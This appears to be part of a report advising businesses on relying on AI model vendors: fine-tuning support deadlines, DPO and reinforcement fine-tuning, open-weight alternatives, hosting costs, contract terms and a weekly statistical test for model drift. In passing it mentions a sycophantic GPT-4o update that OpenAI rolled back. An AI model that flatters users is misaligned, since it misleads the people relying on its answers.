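| Model | Tuning methods | Tuned versions run until |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SFT, DPO | October 1, 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini | SFT | October 1, 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, including mini and nano | SFT, DPO | October 14, 2027 |
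| o4-mini | Reinforcement fine-tuning | October 16, 2027 |

These dates give customers eight or nine months longer with tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than OpenAI does, and Microsoft has already extended some of them. In February, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, gave March 31, 2027 as the end date for tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. According to the post, hundreds of customers were using tuned versions of these two models. When it first extended support, Microsoft explained that some customers couldn't retrain and evaluate a new model in the few months they had left.

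But only existing customers get the extended training. Under Microsoft's schedule, everyone else lost the chance to tune GPT-4.1 when the base model retired on October 14, 2026. OpenAI announced its own shutdown of GPT-4.1 the same day, so a customer who first learned of it then would have been too late to start again at Microsoft.

Microsoft offers direct preference optimisation (DPO) for matching a model to a customer's own style or preferences. It is the closest of Microsoft's methods to tuning on human rankings. Only GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models support it, so a new customer apparently can't buy preference tuning of an OpenAI model from either Microsoft or OpenAI.

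Some new customers can still use reinforcement fine-tuning. Microsoft (2026) made it generally available for GPT-5 in May, though customers need approval. It trains on a grader's scores rather than the pairs of answers that DPO uses, so an adopter could reward correct answers directly or have another model score the tone. In April, Microsoft (2026) added the three GPT-4.1 models as graders. An adopter that uses a model as a grader also takes on that model's biases.

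Microsoft also tunes open-weight models for customers, and in late 2025 it added Qwen3 32B and Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral. It reports that the document company Docusign used tuned models to cut its cost per document by more than half and double its speed. This is a seller's success story, so other customers shouldn't expect the same results, but lower cost and higher speed are the benefits that better prompts are least likely to match.

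Google and Amazon still offered tuning to businesses in May 2026, according to Sawers. Google tuned its own Gemini models through its Vertex AI service, and Amazon tuned Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock. An adopter considering either service should ask which model versions it can tune, whether the service accepts preference pairs, and how long a tuned model stays available after its base model is retired.

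Thinking Machines, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, took a different approach with Tinker, launched in October 2025. Customers write their own training procedure, which can include DPO or full RLHF, and Tinker runs it on open-weight models using LoRA. They can download the result and run it elsewhere, which solves much of the portability problem. They don't have to manage chips, but they need staff who know how to train a model.

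### Open-weight models as the alternative

An adopter that downloads an open-weight model can keep using the same version for as long as it likes, even if the vendor retires it. It can also read every probability the model outputs and tune the model again with a moderate amount of computing. If a hosting company stops running the model, as Microsoft planned to do in 2026 with DeepSeek-R1 and several Llama models, the adopter can take the same parameters to another host.

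Adopters of open-weight models give up less quality than they used to. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind, which matters to organisations that can't use Chinese models.

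Three months is a short delay compared with the age of the models many businesses use. A customer that stays on GPT-4.1 until January will be using a 21-month-old model. But the three-month delay applies only to the best open-weight models, which need far more hardware than the small models a single chip can run. An adopter with one chip should compare a small open-weight model with a cheap closed one, and the difference in quality between those could be larger or smaller.

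An open-weight chat model comes with its developer's preference tuning built in, and the developer may not reveal what its raters preferred. That tuning can also have lowered accuracy, as the biographies Llama-2-Chat writes suggest. If the developer also publishes the base model, the adopter can start from that, but then has to do all the tuning itself. The Allen Institute for AI's models offer the most visibility into training, because the institute publishes a copy from each stage.

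The adopter also has to install security updates, keep spare capacity for busy periods, and have someone available when the system fails. If users find that the model is sycophantic or makes dangerous errors, no vendor will release a corrected version.

### The case for relying on a vendor

For an adopter with few users, a hosted model is much cheaper than running one on rented hardware. An adopter might send 100,000 requests a month, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. At OpenAI's listed prices, a year of this would cost about $300 with GPT-6 Luna and $6,000 with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, excluding any extra reasoning tokens. Renting one H100 chip for a year at $2.74 an hour costs $24,000, not including a backup chip or staff to run it.

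Compared with Luna's price, the chip would break even only at about 8 million requests a month. Paying an outside host per request for an open-weight model avoids most of this fixed cost and lets the adopter move the model later. For many small adopters, that is probably a better alternative to a closed model than renting their own chips.

A vendor can also repair faults faster than most adopters could. OpenAI fixed the image bug in GPT-6 Sol and Luna within three days of release, and began restoring the earlier GPT-4o three days after it finished rolling out the sycophantic update. An adopter running its own model would have avoided the vendor's faulty update, but it would have to notice any such fault itself and have staff able to correct it.

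Adopters sometimes benefit when a vendor retires a model and forces them to switch. On short factual questions, o4-mini gave wrong answers far more often than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. A business that had kept o4-mini out of habit would probably give its customers fewer false answers after switching. Its tuned version of o4-mini might have been better than the original, but the business would have to test that version against the newer model to know whether the switch helped.

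An organisation has good reason to rely on a vendor if its volume is low, an ordinary prompt gives acceptable answers, and it can switch models within the vendor's notice period. It has much less reason to if it has a tuned model it can't replace, needs probabilities to decide which answers to check, or must keep the same version for years because a regulator has approved it.

### Contract terms and tests

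Large customers may be able to negotiate the terms below. Smaller ones usually have to accept the vendor's standard contract, so the tests matter more to them.

| Dependence | Contract term | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Six months between notice and shutdown, with a refund if the vendor gives less | Run the product on a second vendor's model for a day |
| Stability | A dated version, with notice of any change to it | Ask the same questions every week |
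| Visibility | Access to probabilities and a summary of the raters' instructions | Ask questions that have no answer and count the guesses |
| Portability | The right to download tuned models, or to train another model on their answers | Tune a small open-weight model on the exported data |

The contract should name the shutdown date and avoid the word "deprecated", because OpenAI's use of it has caused confusion. It should also fix the price for a set period. According to Digital Matters, Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on January 1, 2027. An exception for safety or compliance is reasonable, but the adopter can ask for the refund to apply even then.

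For the weekly test, the adopter should count changes in both directions. Suppose that on 400 fixed questions, 20 answers have gone from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. If the model hadn't changed, random variation would produce roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction. The difference would rarely exceed twice the square root of the total number of changes, which here is 2 × √28, or about 10.6. The actual difference is 12, so the model has probably got worse. With 100 questions and the same rates of change, the counts would be 5 and 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

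Even if nothing changes, a weekly test with this cut-off will show a false decline about once a year, so the adopter should repeat the test before acting on a result. At GPT-6.1 Sol's price, running 400 short questions a week costs about $2. The test should also check the format of the answers, because a formatting change can break an application even when the answers themselves have improved.

OpenAI customers with a tuned GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 model have until January 14 to run these questions on it and save the answers. After that, they will have nothing to compare a replacement with.
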